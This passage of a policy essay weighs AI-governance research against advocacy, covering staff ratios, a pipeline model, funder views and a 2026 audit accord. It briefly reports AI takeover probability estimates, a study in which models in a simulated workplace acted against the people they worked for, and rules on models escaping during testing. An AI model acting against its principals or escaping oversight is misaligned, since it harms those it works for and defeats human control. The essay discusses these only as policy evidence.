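Feedback between stages also changes the arithmetic, because advocacy can improve policy design. Staff at the Center for AI Policy, for example, learned by asking that the standards agency NIST didn't want to enforce anything. If extra advocacy raises the advocacy chance from 0.2 to 0.3 and the design chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall chance rises to 0.0288. That is an increase of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from the advocacy gain alone. But the advocacy chance might be low because of shortcomings in earlier work.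 The Oxford team that visited British officials in the mid-2010s got plenty of meetings but had little to ask for, a problem more meetings would not have fixed.

The model also counts any policy in force as a success, even a harmful one. Suppose that 70 per cent of the proposals that reach advocates would each do one unit of good, and the rest would each do one unit of harm. An adopted policy is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units on average. Better advocacy gets more policies of both kinds adopted. Research that raised the good share to 80 per cent would increase the average by half, to 0.6. Advocacy achieved the same proportional increase in the first example.

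If each harmful policy does three units of harm, the average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and more advocacy makes things worse. The same research would raise the average to +0.2. Whether to study a policy further before promoting it therefore depends a lot on how harmful a mistake would be.

Jason Green-Lowe thinks this worry is small for rules like the ones the Center for AI Policy proposed. He estimates they would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He values a life at $1 million, which he considers conservative. At that value, the rules would be worth their cost if they cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by about one in a million. Nobody can measure such a small change, but the calculation suggests that modest audit rules can be justified without a precise estimate of the risk. The argument is much weaker for a treaty or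 a state-run AI project, where the possible harm goes far beyond the cost of compliance.

### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025 Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He found staff through organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted them mainly by job title. He counted titles such as "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, and "communications director" and "government relations associate" as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff according to the work of the people around them.

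He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers, everyone who opposes AI regulation, and people who work on recruitment, fundraising or conferences. Some of his narrower choices raise the ratio, and others lower it.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's main estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With credit for researchers' part-time advocacy (his own adjustment) | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |
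| With his own group's ten staff, all treated as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every version, so the imbalance is probably real. Green-Lowe kept the list of names private because some organisations prefer a low profile, but offered to share it with people who had a good reason to see it. The 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA also gives a ratio of 3.6, but takes the figure from Green-Lowe, so there is still only one count.

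The count sorts people by job title, so a policy analyst who spends her week drafting bills counts as a researcher, although her work is policy design. It also has only two categories for the pipeline's five stages, so it can't show whether the field is short of drafters or of people who help regulators write guidance. Green-Lowe thinks drafting is neglected too, and his list of orphaned policies is about that shortage.

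### The case for moving people into advocacy

In his main argument, Green-Lowe ranks each kind of work by how far it is from changing what AI companies do. Legislators and regulators can change it directly, so he puts them at level 0. Advocates who persuade them are at level 1, and people who draft proposals for the advocates are at level 2. Commentary on proposals is level 3, and general theory is level 4. He puts RAND's 73-page paper on extinction risk from AI at level 4 at least, because most of its recommendations are for further research.

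He compares the field to a building site. A surveyor is well worth hiring for a crew of 1,000, because the survey makes all of their work more efficient. On a site with two workers, the second one should put up walls. This reasoning fits a simple formula, in which A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and k is how much each researcher adds to every advocate's effectiveness:

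output = A × (1 + kR)

If each researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective, 56 advocates and 202 researchers produce 56 × 3.02, or about 169 units of output. Moving 50 researchers into advocacy raises output by 58 per cent, to 106 × 2.52, or about 267 units. With these numbers, the best split of the 258 people would be 179 advocates and 79 researchers.

The formula gives this answer because it assumes that everyone who changes jobs immediately becomes an average advocate, and that the hundredth advocate achieves as much as the first. A survey also helps only one building site, while advocates in several countries can use the same research finding for years. If those differences are large enough, three researchers per advocate could be about right. The ratio only describes how the field currently divides its staff, so it can't show what the next person would achieve in either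 job.

Green-Lowe's accounts of his meetings are better evidence. In December 2024 at least five congressional offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two months later he met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Researchers had settled all these points long before, but someone still had to explain them to the offices.

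CeSIA's head wants at least one advocate for each researcher, and perhaps three. On Green-Lowe's numbers, the first target would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy, and the second about 138. The CeSIA head's main argument is that AI companies already know about precautions they don't take. He cites ratings by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored 35 per cent for risk management. A company that adopted all its competitors' good practices would have scored 59 per cent.

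Political will could therefore have closed a gap of 24 points without any new research. But 41 points would have remained, and some of the missing practices may not have been developed yet.

He also uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as it is, and at 7 per cent under a strong, enforced international agreement. He later raised the second figure to about 19 per cent and said that much depends on how well governments carry out the agreement. Even if these guesses are right, they compare a world that has such an agreement with one that doesn't. One more lobbyist wouldn't bring the agreement about alone, so the estimates are little help in judging how much difference she would make.

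### Where research still holds policy back

One of the essay's readers doubted that current best practices would be enough, because future systems that keep learning after their release could make today's tests obsolete. CeSIA's head replied that people would find out whether the known measures work by applying them. Incident reports and independent tests produce evidence that companies have little reason to publish unless a law requires it. This is a good answer where a usable test exists, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to verify that a training run is happening and has no method for doing so.

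His own experience also supports some kinds of research. In all his presentations to policymakers, he now uses a paper on "agentic misalignment", in which models in a simulated workplace acted against the people they worked for. Before it appeared, he thought there were already enough demonstrations of AI systems behaving dangerously. If one experiment can improve every briefing, some researchers still add a lot to what advocates achieve. He also wants more research on which arguments persuade officials, since hardly anyone studies that systematically.

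DNA synthesis screening supports his side less well than he suggests. He calls it the "canonical example" of an obvious, fairly cheap measure that governments are too slow to require. But President Biden had made the decision with his 2023 order, and the technical standards and checks were still missing. A more determined government would have paid for faster work, so one could call that a lack of political will too. But if "political will" covers every failure to spend money, it no longer identifies a single stage, and it can't help a funder decide whether to fund advocacy or technical work.

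Poor advocacy can also make later success less likely. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that a premature campaign can unite its opponents, and that a failed bill may convince other legislators that the case for it was weak. Green-Lowe replies that the opposition would appear whenever a serious bill did. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, so they would have noticed a safety bill anyway. That is more than five lobbyists for each advocate in Green-Lowe's count, although the companies would employ most of them even if nobody campaigned on AI safety.

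California offers a partial test of Leicht's worry. Within about 15 months of the SB 1047 veto, California and New York both had weaker laws on advanced AI, so the defeat didn't end the effort. But nobody can tell whether a different first bill would have led to stronger laws.

### What funders and field leaders want

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was cautious for a long time because its staff weren't sure which policies would help. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser had found very little agreement on goals, but in 2023 he wrote that "much has changed" and listed policies he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. Green-Lowe considers even that list too hesitant. His argument is strong for whistleblower protection and audits, which most experts support and legislators can repeal, but weaker for policies that would be hard to undo.

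Uncertainty about policy doesn't explain every grant decision, and the reasons for turning down the Center for AI Policy are still in dispute. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving has argued that many people about to join research organisations would do more good by founding or joining groups that train and recruit others. She shares the doubt about adding more researchers, but she favours field-building, which may produce advocates or more researchers.

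In the February 2026 survey, 58 leaders in the field each chose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources. Their answers are closer to what a funder needs to know than a staff ratio is. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent, or about nine people.

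This supports a shift towards dealing with governments and companies, but it doesn't settle the argument about policy researchers, because "policy and governance" can include research, drafting and advocacy. Some respondents work for the organisations that would receive the money.

In memos for the same summit, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety lacked talented people more than money. If so, the field loses out when a good researcher becomes an average lobbyist, and hiring experienced lobbyists from outside the field makes more sense. Green-Lowe found such people hard to hire because they often have families and mortgages, while grants in the field often last only six or twelve months. Longer grants would let advocacy groups hire experienced lobbyists without taking anyone away from research.

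### Different limits for different policies

The evidence better supports a separate limiting stage for each policy than a single one for the whole field. SB 1047 had fairly complete text for compulsory audits of AI companies, but the governor vetoed it, so advocacy and adoption were the obvious places for more effort. The EU's rules for models that escape during testing may need better drafting, because the AI Act exempts research. Verification of large training runs still needs technical work. The most urgent need for the new American rules on DNA screening may be money for NIST.

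A funder could replace the invented probabilities with a record of real proposals, listing for each one the last stage it completed, who then rejected or neglected it, and any reason they gave. If 40 proposals had finished drafts and only five had reached a legislator, that would be a better argument for hiring advocates than any ratio of job titles. The money should go to drafters instead if most of the 40 had reached legislators who found them too vague.

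The limiting stage can also change within months. In an essay published shortly before the hacking incidents of summer 2026 became public, CeSIA's head expected that warning signs would rarely move politicians who weren't already prepared for them. By the end of September, six companies had signed the White House accord on outside audits, and members of both parties in Congress were proposing AI legislation. Advocates still have to persuade Congress to make audits compulsory. But the companies have promised audits for which no common test exists, so engineers and drafters who can write one are more valuable than they were in the spring.
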